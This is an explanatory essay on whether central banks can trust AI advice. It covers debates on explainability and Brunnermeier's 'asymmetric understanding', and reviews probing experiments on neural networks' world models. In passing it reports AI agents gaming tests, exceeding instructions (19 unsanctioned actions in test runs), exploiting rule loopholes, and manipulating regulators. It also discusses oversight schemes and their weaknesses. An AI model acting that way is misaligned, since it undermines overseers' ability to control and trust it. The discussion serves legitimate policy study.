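Authorities constantly review how banks manage their risks. They have many earlier cases to draw on, the rules rarely change during a review, and officials can usually correct a mistake. A global crisis differs in all these respects. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in detail from the last. Political leaders take charge, and courts and parliaments may accept the suspension of a law that obstructs the response. The solution may also be new, so a system trained on earlier crises would have no example of it. Danielsson and Uthemann, for instance, credit Sweden's central bank with creating the model of splitting a failing bank into a good bank and a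 bad bank in 1992.

The warning about the mid-sized bank falls in between. Danielsson and Uthemann group routine forecasting with microprudential risk management, but they say dealing with the failure of a small bank involves limited data and partly changeable rules. By these criteria, AI is better suited to issuing the warning than to deciding what the central bank should do next.

None of the six criteria concerns explanation, which Danielsson and Uthemann discussed separately. In the 2024 version of their paper, they wrote that it is essential for AI to be able to explain its reasoning, as people have to, and that a system that cannot is suitable only for some applications.

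### The case for dropping the demand

In a later column, *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson argues that authorities should not "persist in demanding features such as explainable models". He regards such demands as a leftover from the time before AI. Banks that adopt AI gain an immediate advantage, their competitors have to follow, and the authorities have to go along. In his 2025 slides, Danielsson adds that a system's after-the-fact explanations are partial and often misleading, and that probably nobody will be able to reconstruct a decision years later. Forcing firms to open up their models would also make them less competitive and easier to attack. He advises authorities to stop "asking for the impossible" and put their effort elsewhere.

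In a column for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he and Uthemann argue that authorities should build their own AI and connect it directly to the banks' systems to test how those systems respond. They also recommend setting up facilities that release liquidity automatically, since a crisis driven by AI may last minutes. Finally, they want authorities to keep track of which AI systems each bank uses, who supplied them and how the developers trained them.

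Most of this concerns the banks' AI. A direct link might show an authority how a bank's system would react to a sudden fall in bond prices, but it would not help the examiner judge a warning from the central bank's own system or help the central bank defend its decision in court.

"Impossible" may also be too strong, since the same slides describe explainability in the most advanced models as limited but improving. They also state that the most vital problems call for the best explanations, and that AI has the least knowledge of these problems. If so, dropping the demand for explanations everywhere would remove it where it matters most. BIS's *Managing explanations* supports Danielsson's view of the difficulty. It finds that complex AI models would have difficulty meeting existing rules on model risk, but it urges authorities to promote sound management of that risk.

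### What it means to understand something

Brunnermeier presented *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) at Jackson Hole, the annual symposium of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. He starts from a standard assumption in economics, that people may know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. If one trader predicts that interest rates will rise next, another trader knows what event that means, even if they disagree about its probability. Economists call differences in what people know asymmetric information, and people can reduce it by talking, monitoring each other or writing contracts. Brunnermeier is interested in cases where talking fails because one side lacks the other's categories, as the examiner would if the warning rested on a pattern with no name.

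His definition of understanding is more demanding than accurate prediction. An agent understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if its answer would stay the same when someone added any further correct detail about how the phenomenon works. The question has to specify the quantity to find, a, the set of interventions or rule changes under which the answer must hold, and a tolerance, ε. A model M then amounts to understanding if, for every correct refinement M′ and every intervention i in the set,

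‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

Suppose a central bank wants to predict, to within 0.5 percentage points, what share of a bank's deposits will leave next month. A coarse model fitted to past data predicts 4.0 per cent. A refined model predicts that 3 per cent of insured deposits and 15 per cent of uninsured deposits will leave. Under present rules the state insures 90 per cent of the deposits, so the refined model's overall prediction is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2 per cent. The two predictions differ by 0.2 points, which is within the tolerance, so the central bank does not need the extra detail for this forecast.

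Now the government lowers the insurance limit, and only half of the deposits remain insured. The refined prediction rises to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 15 = 9 per cent. The coarse model has no category for insurance, so it still predicts 4 per cent. The difference is 5 points, ten times the tolerance. If the central bank's question covers rule changes like this one, the coarse model does not amount to understanding, however well it has forecast outflows so far. If the question covers only the present rules, the model passes the test against this refinement. Brunnermeier notes that the test can refute understanding but never confirm it, because another correct refinement might still overturn the model's answer.

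Understanding between two parties is *asymmetric* if one understands, in this sense, how the other will respond to the relevant situations and interventions, while the other's best available model of the first fails the test and is systematically wrong. The payment network that produced the examiner's warning does not meet this definition, however hard it is to interpret, because it models banks and predicts nothing about the examiner. A trading agent trained on everything a central bank has published might meet it, and so might an adviser that had learned which warnings examiners act on, much as a human simulator learns what they will believe.

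Brunnermeier also defines *collective understanding*, in which each member of a group holds part of a model and institutions join the parts. The examiner, for example, may know nothing about payment software and rely on a colleague who understands it. Brunnermeier considers this reliance justified if each part has at least one member who understands it and if institutions can evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. When the experts are people, those institutions include professional standards, peer review and courts. An AI adviser could violate the first condition by contributing a part that no member of the group understands.

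### Move 37 and aspirin

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Brunnermeier considers this a case of asymmetric understanding, which ended when the commentators worked out the move's logic. He fears that central bankers will have similar experiences with more serious consequences. Traders' AI might arrange positions so that the central bank has to provide emergency liquidity, and the central bank might not realise this until it no longer has a choice.

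Move 37 fits his definition imperfectly, because the definition requires one party to understand the other's responses, whereas Brunnermeier's evidence is that AlphaGo understood the game. The episode better illustrates the examiner's position, in which a system that evaluates a situation well produces an output that looks wrong to experts.

But a surprising output can also be bad advice. Danielsson and Uthemann recount how, in the 1980s, a program called EURISKO defeated its human competitors in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the fleet manoeuvrable. The tactic exploited a loophole in the rules and would have put a real admiral in serious trouble. When a system recommends something strange, the examiner cannot tell from the strangeness alone whether the advice is good, like move 37, or bad, like EURISKO's tactic. An explanation would be most useful before the result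 is known.

People can sometimes do without an explanation, as they did with aspirin. Companies sold it from 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it works until 1971. In the meantime, doctors relied on clinical observation and statistics, and Vane's discovery did not change how they prescribed it. By Brunnermeier's definition, society had understood aspirin all along for the questions that mattered, because the deeper explanation did not change the answers.

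Brunnermeier attributes this to three properties of a drug. It is stable, so the result of a trial remains valid. It is not strategic, so it cannot falsify evidence about itself. And it acts in a limited way that a finite number of trials can cover. An AI agent may lack all three, since developers update it, it may be able to game its tests, and its range of possible actions grows with its abilities. He therefore wants approval of AI products to be provisional, with continued monitoring and a way to withdraw them, as drug regulators can withdraw a medicine.

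A neural network that monitors payments with fixed weights is closer to aspirin than to an AI agent. It stays the same until someone retrains it, has no strategy, and outputs only a probability. Its past results may still not be enough to justify relying on it, because the banks it monitors can change. Unlike a patient's body, a bank can learn which payment patterns trigger an alarm and avoid them. The past results also come mostly from calm years. Missing explanations are therefore a smaller problem for routine forecasts under stable rules than for advice about an intervention that will change how banks behave.

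### Approval without control

Brunnermeier considers requiring a person to authorise any AI action above a certain threshold, so that somebody is liable for it. If the threshold is too high, the AI acts unchecked when it matters most. If it is too low, the approvers gradually come to sign whatever they are sent. Even with a well-chosen threshold, an approver who cannot understand an action approves it blindly, so the rule restores liability but not control. The rule might even make decisions worse, because an examiner who has to answer for advice that nobody can assess has a reason to choose whatever will be easiest to defend afterwards.

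Another proposal is that no AI model or AI-based financial product should reach the public unless the supervisor already has a more capable model. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities could afford this, since a high-performing private system costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Even if an authority could afford such a model, its own staff would not be able to follow the model's advice.

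A central bank could instead have several AI systems check each piece of advice. Brunnermeier warns that this helps only if the checkers differ. If each one misses a certain kind of fraud 10 per cent of the time, three independent checkers will all miss it in 0.1 per cent of cases, but three copies of the same model will all miss it in 10 per cent. Somebody also has to understand the group of checkers well enough to trust its verdict, so the original problem remains.

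Since supervisors may never be able to read the systems they oversee, many of his other proposals try to make reading them less necessary:

- Regulators would keep a separate trading venue for people, so that trading could continue if the AI-driven market failed. To deal with collusion that leaves no evidence of intent, the law could attach liability to outcomes.
- Central banks would adopt simple, strict rules, because every refinement gives a better-informed opponent something to exploit. Deliberate vagueness about rescues would no longer work, since AI can infer unstated rules from past behaviour. Only real randomness within announced limits would remain unpredictable.
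- Central banks might also intervene directly in bond and credit markets instead of relying on traders to pass on their policy.
- Supervisors could vet the models that banks use and influence the goals that developers train them on. Brunnermeier suggests leaving those goals openly incomplete, so that a system has a reason to defer to people.
- Stress tests would include the failure or sudden withdrawal of a widely used AI model. In the slides for his talk, Brunnermeier gives the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Mythos in June 2026 as an example of dependence on AI.

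Simple rules restrict good risks along with bad ones, and separate venues make each market less liquid. Brunnermeier acknowledges both drawbacks and describes blunt rules as a retreat.

### How much the arguments prove

Danielsson and Uthemann describe a plausible sequence of events, which they do not claim to have observed. When they wrote, anecdotal evidence suggested that authorities used AI mostly for routine forecasting, basic text analysis and simple data processing. Advice becomes compulsion only if staff cannot read the system, refusing its advice looks very damaging, and no independent forecast exists. An authority can make sure it has an independent forecast by keeping other models and people who know how to use them. To support their claim that trust grows, Danielsson and Uthemann compare AI advice with computers that land aircraft, perform surgery and drive cars. People can come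 to trust those computers by seeing them do those tasks, so the comparison is no evidence that an authority would extend its trust from one task to another, which is what worries them.

Brunnermeier describes his policy discussion as speculative and writes that the advantages of AI "likely outweigh the downside risks". He focuses on the bad scenario so that authorities can prepare for it. The evidence he cites concerns parts of that scenario. In one set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These tests show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not that they understand their supervisors better than their supervisors understand them. No study he cites measures whether trading systems can predict a central bank better than the bank can predict them, and he lists measuring the gap between AI's understanding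 and society's as a task for future research.

He also claims more in his introduction than in his definitions. In the introduction, he writes that the other party cannot interpret an AI agent's decision rule "even in principle", but later in the paper the asymmetry lasts only while no adequate translation is available in practice. The later claim is easier to defend, because experts came to understand move 37, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem counts against untranslatability in principle, at least for natural latents.

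The audience at Jackson Hole treated the paper as a prompt for discussion. According to Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026), Boston Fed president Susan Collins thought papers that "frame stark alternatives" could help the debate, but she and other central bankers were paying more attention to the near-term effects of AI.

Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago, the official discussant, asks in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"* whether the contest is really between people and AI, since both sides will have people who use AI. If central banks can obtain comparable systems, which Danielsson considers unlikely, this weakens the case for a lopsided game. Rajan also asks whether people are any easier to explain than AI. Brunnermeier's paper gives a partial answer, which is that we have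 learned from centuries of experience how much detail we need to predict human behaviour, but nobody has established this for AI agents.

Rajan suspects that correlated behaviour is the greatest danger, but questions how likely it is. He asked three chatbots to rewrite a nursery rhyme more elegantly and got three different answers. A single prompt is weak evidence about trading, but Brunnermeier cites research that also supports Rajan's doubt, in which language models coordinated less than simpler learning algorithms did. If different vendors' systems also represent banks differently, a second opinion is more useful than Danielsson and Uthemann fear.

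Rajan points out that finance already has ways to deal with people and firms whose reasoning others cannot check. Lenders ask for collateral, and regulators require banks to hold capital against losses. The examiner could recommend the emergency loan on condition that the bank pledges good securities worth more than the loan. If the system's warning proves wrong, the central bank gets its money back without having understood the warning. Collateral would not protect the bank from a run if news of the loan leaked, so the decision to act would still depend on how much the examiner could trust the system. Rajan thinks Brunnermeier's larger policy changes need "more experience and debate".

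## Experiments on what neural networks represent

How far an examiner can trust an AI system's warning depends partly on whether the system has a sound model of banks. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows the true condition of every bank. Researchers have instead trained networks on records from small worlds they know completely, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, and compared what the networks represent with the facts of those worlds.

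### A board that nobody mentioned

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip those discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, each written as the name of a square. The lists contained no board, colours or rules, and the network's only task was to continue a game with a legal move, whether or not the move was good.

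The researchers trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the championship version's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the random-game version and 93 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

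The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that used only weighted sums got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, little better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best point in the network. On an untrained network these more powerful probes got about 26 per cent wrong, so they were not simply working out the board from the moves.

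To find out whether the network used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, against 2.68 without the adjustment. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the altered board, and the average was 0.06, against 2.59. The network could not have memorised what to do on those boards, so this is good evidence that it has a world model and uses it to predict moves.

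The same technique can explain a single move. The researchers changed the represented disc on each square in turn and recorded how much less likely the chosen move became. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. An examiner would want a similar explanation of the warning about the mid-sized bank, such as a list of the facts about its lenders for which a change in the network's representation would have removed the warning.

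### Mine and yours

The simpler probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained them to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, instead of black, white or empty. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent. A weighted sum cannot convert one description into the other, because "mine" means black on odd turns and white on even ones. Using these categories, they could flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

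This translation is easy to learn, but the researchers knew the rules of Othello and could check each guess against the real board. Someone who had tried only the labels "black" and "white" for the pieces might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

The represented board does not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Changing the represented board still changed the late predictions as it should, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network apparently uses both the board and shortcuts, so an explanation based on the board might be faithful at move 20 but incomplete at move 50. *Mechanistic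 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that this kind of mixture is typical of language models and matters for how far people can trust them.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that a probe might pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. Accuracy reached 99 per cent in some cases, even when the matching procedure had no paired examples to learn from. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models learned to represent the board. However, networks trained on the same games could share the same shortcuts.

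Their models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Models trained on all the championship games made illegal moves 3 to 14 per cent of the time when producing one move, but their error rate for two moves was 22 to 37 per cent. For models trained on the full set of random games, the rates were below 0.1 per cent for one move and 3 to 6 per cent for two.

Ordinary test games may also miss a network's errors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an adversary that searches for legal chess games in which a network will break the rules. The adversary exposed serious weaknesses in networks trained on various datasets and by various methods. A bank that wants to hide its condition resembles this adversary more than it resembles a randomly chosen test case. Other evidence from chess is more favorable. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead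 in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, represents good future moves internally and that its choice depends on them in some positions. A collection of simple rules of thumb would not do this.

### Above, below and behind

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a model of physical space in a general-purpose language model, the 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They wrote short descriptions, such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

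If the model represents space as people do, the direction for "above" in its activations should be opposite to the direction for "below", and adding "above" to "right" should give "diagonally above and right". The researchers found this pattern after reducing the activations to the three dimensions that best captured the differences between relations. In those dimensions, the sums for flat arrangements were within 6 degrees of the expected direction on average. In the full activations, the average gap was 67 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for two unrelated directions, so the pattern is a small part of what the model computes.

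Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a relation to the activations just before the model said where an object was. The answer changed as intended in 446 of 600 trials. The success rate was 100 per cent for above, below and left, 79 per cent for right, 62 per cent for in front and 5 per cent for behind. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several words, but this does not explain the failure with "behind". The successes are also ambiguous, because the researchers scored the answer by its wording, and adding a direction so late might have made the word "above" more likely without moving the object in any internal picture of the room. The Othello experiments are more convincing because changing one disc affected moves elsewhere on the board, and the network had to compute those effects.

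The experiment covers only objects that stay still. An adviser also needs to predict what will happen after an action.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can learn about actions the same way it learns about text. Zhu explains that developers can write out a record of actions and their results and train the model to predict what comes next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested how well such a model can stand in for the real environment. In each of five text-only environments, the model read the history and the latest action and had to predict the environment's exact response.

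The table compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given three examples, with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on tens of thousands of records. The last column shows the consistency ratio for longer sequences. An agent chose its actions inside the trained simulator, and the researchers then replayed them in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start.

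| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, exact predictions | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, exact predictions | Consistency ratio of trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | Not applicable |

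Training made the small model very accurate in environments with fixed rules and a limited set of situations. In the shopping environment, the simulator could not reproduce the variety of search results, and its errors misled agents. When the researchers started the simulator from real search results, the ratio for one agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

A simulator can have a good ratio and still overstate how often an agent will succeed. In the science tasks, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 50 per cent of the time inside the simulator, but only 37 per cent of the time when the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. The ratio was still 0.99, because GPT-4-turbo succeeded about as often when it worked in the real environment directly.

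The simulator was less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the ones in its training data. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained it on 4,000 science records from GPT-4o alone, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. With the same number of records from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, the ratio rose to 0.81. A central bank's simulator trained mostly on well-run banks might likewise be least reliable for a bank whose managers are panicking.

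Even an imperfect simulator can improve decisions. In the shopping tasks a purchase is final, so the researchers let agents simulate the outcome before paying and keep shopping if the simulator predicted failure. All seven agents did better. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18 to 33 per cent when it was allowed at most two checks, but only to 26 per cent when it was allowed up to 50. The researchers think repeated checking changed the agents' behaviour and made the simulation less accurate. An emergency loan is also hard to take back, and a central bank that simulated one rescue after another might likewise drift towards plans that work only in its simulator.

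### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Planetary motion is a revealing test of what a neural network represents because it can be predicted in two very different ways. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the paths by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both methods give good forecasts as long as nothing disturbs the planets.

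Suppose, however, that the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving exactly fast enough to escape, and Newton's law predicts that it would never return. A forecaster who only extrapolated from the planet's past positions would keep predicting the old circle until new observations contradicted it.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stopped moving.

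They used an inductive bias probe to find out what the network had learned. The probe examines how a network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples, without reading its activations. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so the network's choice among them reveals its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some rules over others. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules based on masses, positions and velocities.

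In one of the simpler worlds, someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The network receives only the steps. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, adapt the trained network to 100 walks labelled by their final positions, and then have it label other walks. If the network keeps track of the position, it should give the same label to "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay", which both end at position 2.

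After repeating this with 100 random sets of labels, they calculate two scores. Let φ(x) be the true position after walk x, and m_D(x) the label that the network gives to x after learning from dataset D. Before rescaling, the scores are

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB is low if the network treats identical positions as different, and D-IB is low if it treats different positions as identical. Both scores are needed because a network that labelled everything 0 would have a perfect R-IB. Two different positions receive the same random label half the time, so the researchers rescale the scores to run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

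A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always predicted a legal next step on the five-position line, but its R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB 0.68. In Othello, more than 99 per cent of its preferred moves were legal, with an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same Othello test, so learning the game had not made the network more inclined to base new rules on the board. The trained network tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers adapted a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

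These results are compatible with those for Othello-GPT, because a network may use the board to find legal moves and still rely on something cruder when it learns a new task. Random labels are also a hard test, since two boards that differ by one disc receive unrelated labels. On the more natural task of identifying the colour with more discs, earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent.

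The orbit network did badly on natural tasks as well. Vafa and colleagues adapted it to 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then adapted it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and its predictions were poor.

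Finally, they adapted it to predict forces in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program could combine sums, products, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials, so it could express Newton's law. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When the program analysed predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

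The network could infer very little about a planet's mass from its orbit, because light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. Newton's formula needs that mass. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the training data, so that only the distance still varied within a system, but the formulas were still wrong.

Forecasting tests could not reveal the fault because every test system obeyed the same regularities as the training systems. No sun lost mass and no planet was pushed off course, so a network could predict well by continuing curves, without representing forces. Vafa, Chen and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with taxi routes in Manhattan. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks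 in that experiment predicted the next step of a route almost perfectly but often had no coherent map of the streets, and that small disturbances led them to invalid routes.

### Kepler or Newton by design

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure to choices its designers had made, including how they encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, the unit that a language model reads. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, so it had to learn from data which intervals were close together, and it did so only partly. The best weighted sum of the numbers representing each token explained 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinate. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds, from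 which it would be hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

In a simpler world of waves, Liu and colleagues measured how this problem depends on the number of intervals, V, and the amount of training data, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here R² is the share of the variation that the best weighted sum explains. Doubling the number of intervals makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data.

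An alternative to tokens is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well despite errors in its earlier predictions. With the best amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

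The network still did not learn forces properly until they limited how much of the past it could see. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one over a short interval Δ:

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − Δ² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions has too little history to fit Kepler's ellipse, so it has to learn Newton's force. In the experiments, the length of the network's memory determined which it learned. With two positions, linear probes explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force. With 100, they explained about 90 per cent, but probes for the size and shape of the ellipse reached 99.8 per cent.

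The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks by forecasting accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that represented forces.

Liu and colleagues' reply shows that the original failure was avoidable, but not whether the repaired network understands gravity in the sense that Vafa and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, not the inductive bias probe, so they did not test whether the network would apply Newton's law to a new task. They also gave every sun the same mass. If the masses varied, two positions would reveal a planet's location and speed but not how strongly its sun was pulling it, and the shortest memory would no longer be enough. They knew which limit to impose because they already knew Newton's law.

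How far ahead a network must predict during training also affects what it represents. Zhong and colleagues found that training a network to predict several future steps at once makes it represent different histories more similarly if they lead to the same future. This training can also create false shortcuts. In a world with only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E, a network trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that appeared nowhere in the data. They reduced such errors by also training the network's predicted internal states to match the states it later reached.

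### When a central bank changes the rules

A network that monitors banks could easily be a Kepler, predicting well without representing the underlying causes. Suppose that for 14 years only desperate banks have borrowed from the central bank's overnight facility. A network trained on those years may learn to treat such borrowing as a sign of trouble, and its warnings may be excellent. Then the central bank encourages every bank to use the facility routinely. Sound banks start to borrow, and the network flags them all as troubled. No test on the earlier data could have distinguished it from a network that represented why banks borrow. Brunnermeier's definition of understanding is meant to detect this weakness, which researchers measured in the orbit experiment.

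A central bank could use a version of the inductive bias probe. It would adapt its network to a few examples of a new task, such as predicting which banks would survive without the facility, and check whether the network treated banks in similar condition alike. It would first have to define "condition" because, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, their method can only compare a network with a world model that someone has already specified. With simulated banks, the central bank would know each bank's true condition, but only as the simulator defines it.

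### From small worlds to the largest models

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to continue sequences can acquire a world model and use it. The orbit network forecasts very accurately without having acquired the model people would expect. Neither result shows how often these outcomes occur in the largest models of 2026, which have far more weights and have learned from text that states Newton's law. These models can also write a program to calculate an orbit instead of relying on what their activations represent.

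Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of mid-2025. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the law of gravitation, which they could have recited. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results don't show what current models can do. They do illustrate that a model can be able to state a law without being able to apply it to unlabelled figures, which an adviser on banks would often need to do.

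Increasing a model's size helps more in some environments than in others. In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, models with about 1.5 billion weights already captured most of the household environment, while larger ones kept improving in the shopping and software environments. For the software tools, accuracy was still rising after 160,000 examples. Banking is closer to shopping than to a household with fixed rules, and it offers far fewer examples of the events that matter most. A larger model may well represent banks better than a small one, but researchers cannot confirm this as they did for Othello, where they could compare the board represented in the model with the real one.

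## Experiments that read a model's internal states

An examiner who wants to know why a system flagged a bank may not know which fact to probe for. Newer methods start from the activations and try to turn their contents into a form people can use, such as a list of labelled features, a paragraph of text or a set of exercises.

### Splitting activations into features

A large language model's activations at any one point in its calculation consist of a few thousand numbers, far fewer than the concepts it can represent. Each number therefore contributes to many concepts, and researchers learn little from looking at one alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero for any given text. Researchers call the entries features and hope each one corresponds to a single concept.

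If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes the features, h, and then a reconstruction, x′:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x′ = W₂h

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training leaves the language model as it is and adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The squared error pushes the autoencoder to preserve information, while the sum of the feature values, ‖h‖₁, pushes it to use few features. The number α sets the balance between them. Each feature's column in W₂ is a direction in the activations. Researchers can add a multiple of that column to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, and see how the output changes.

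This training does not label the features. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages in which it is most active and asking another language model what those passages have in common. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) tried another method on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using an autoencoder with 16,384 features. They strengthened one feature at a time while the model completed a sentence about the meaning of the word "X". They list features 471 and 2691 as finance-related. The model wrote about an organisation's credit or financial risk when they strengthened feature 471, but gave a vague definition of giving, yielding or producing when they strengthened feature 2691.

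They then steered feature 471 while the model rated sentences about companies' financial health on a five-point scale. The number of "very positive" sentences it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953. Oddly, a feature labelled as credit risk helped mainly with very good news. A comparison with unrelated features would help show whether the label had anything to do with the improvement.

Tatsat and Shater also built an alarm for biased loan notes, which measures the share of active features related to bias. A note that called a single mother with irregular income a high risk scored 41 per cent, and the alarm flagged it. A neutral note about income and debt scored 25 per cent and passed. The analysts made up both notes as illustrations. If a quarter of the active features in a harmless note are labelled as related to bias, the labels are too loose for a bank to use as evidence of discrimination.

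### A scan of economic concepts

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used a larger Google model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, with an autoencoder of 131,072 features. They chose 46 economic topics in advance, such as leverage and monetary policy, and had a language model write sample texts about each. They assigned a feature to a topic if it responded strongly and selectively to that topic's texts, which left 7,278 features. As a check, they steered the model towards one topic at a time and asked it for three economic concepts. Steering towards derivatives, for example, produced words like "option" and "straddle".

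The researchers next gave the model newspaper articles and asked whether each would raise or lower an economic quantity, such as employment. They measured the model's leaning as ℓ, the logarithm of the probability of "increase" divided by the probability of "decrease". The contribution of feature j to that leaning is

cⱼ = Σₛ zⱼₛ × ∂ℓ/∂zⱼₛ

where zⱼₛ is the feature's value at position s in the article. If a feature has a value of 5 at one word, and raising that value by 1 would raise ℓ by 0.02, the feature contributes 0.1 there. This is an approximation that works best for small changes.

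The contributions varied sensibly with the question. Corporate finance supplied 61 per cent of the total for forecasts of business investment, and financial markets supplied the largest share, 31 per cent, for forecasts of the interest rate on top-rated bonds. The examiner might learn from a similar scan that a warning drew mostly on liquidity and counterparty risk. The scan would not identify the counterparty or show whether the model had judged the risk correctly.

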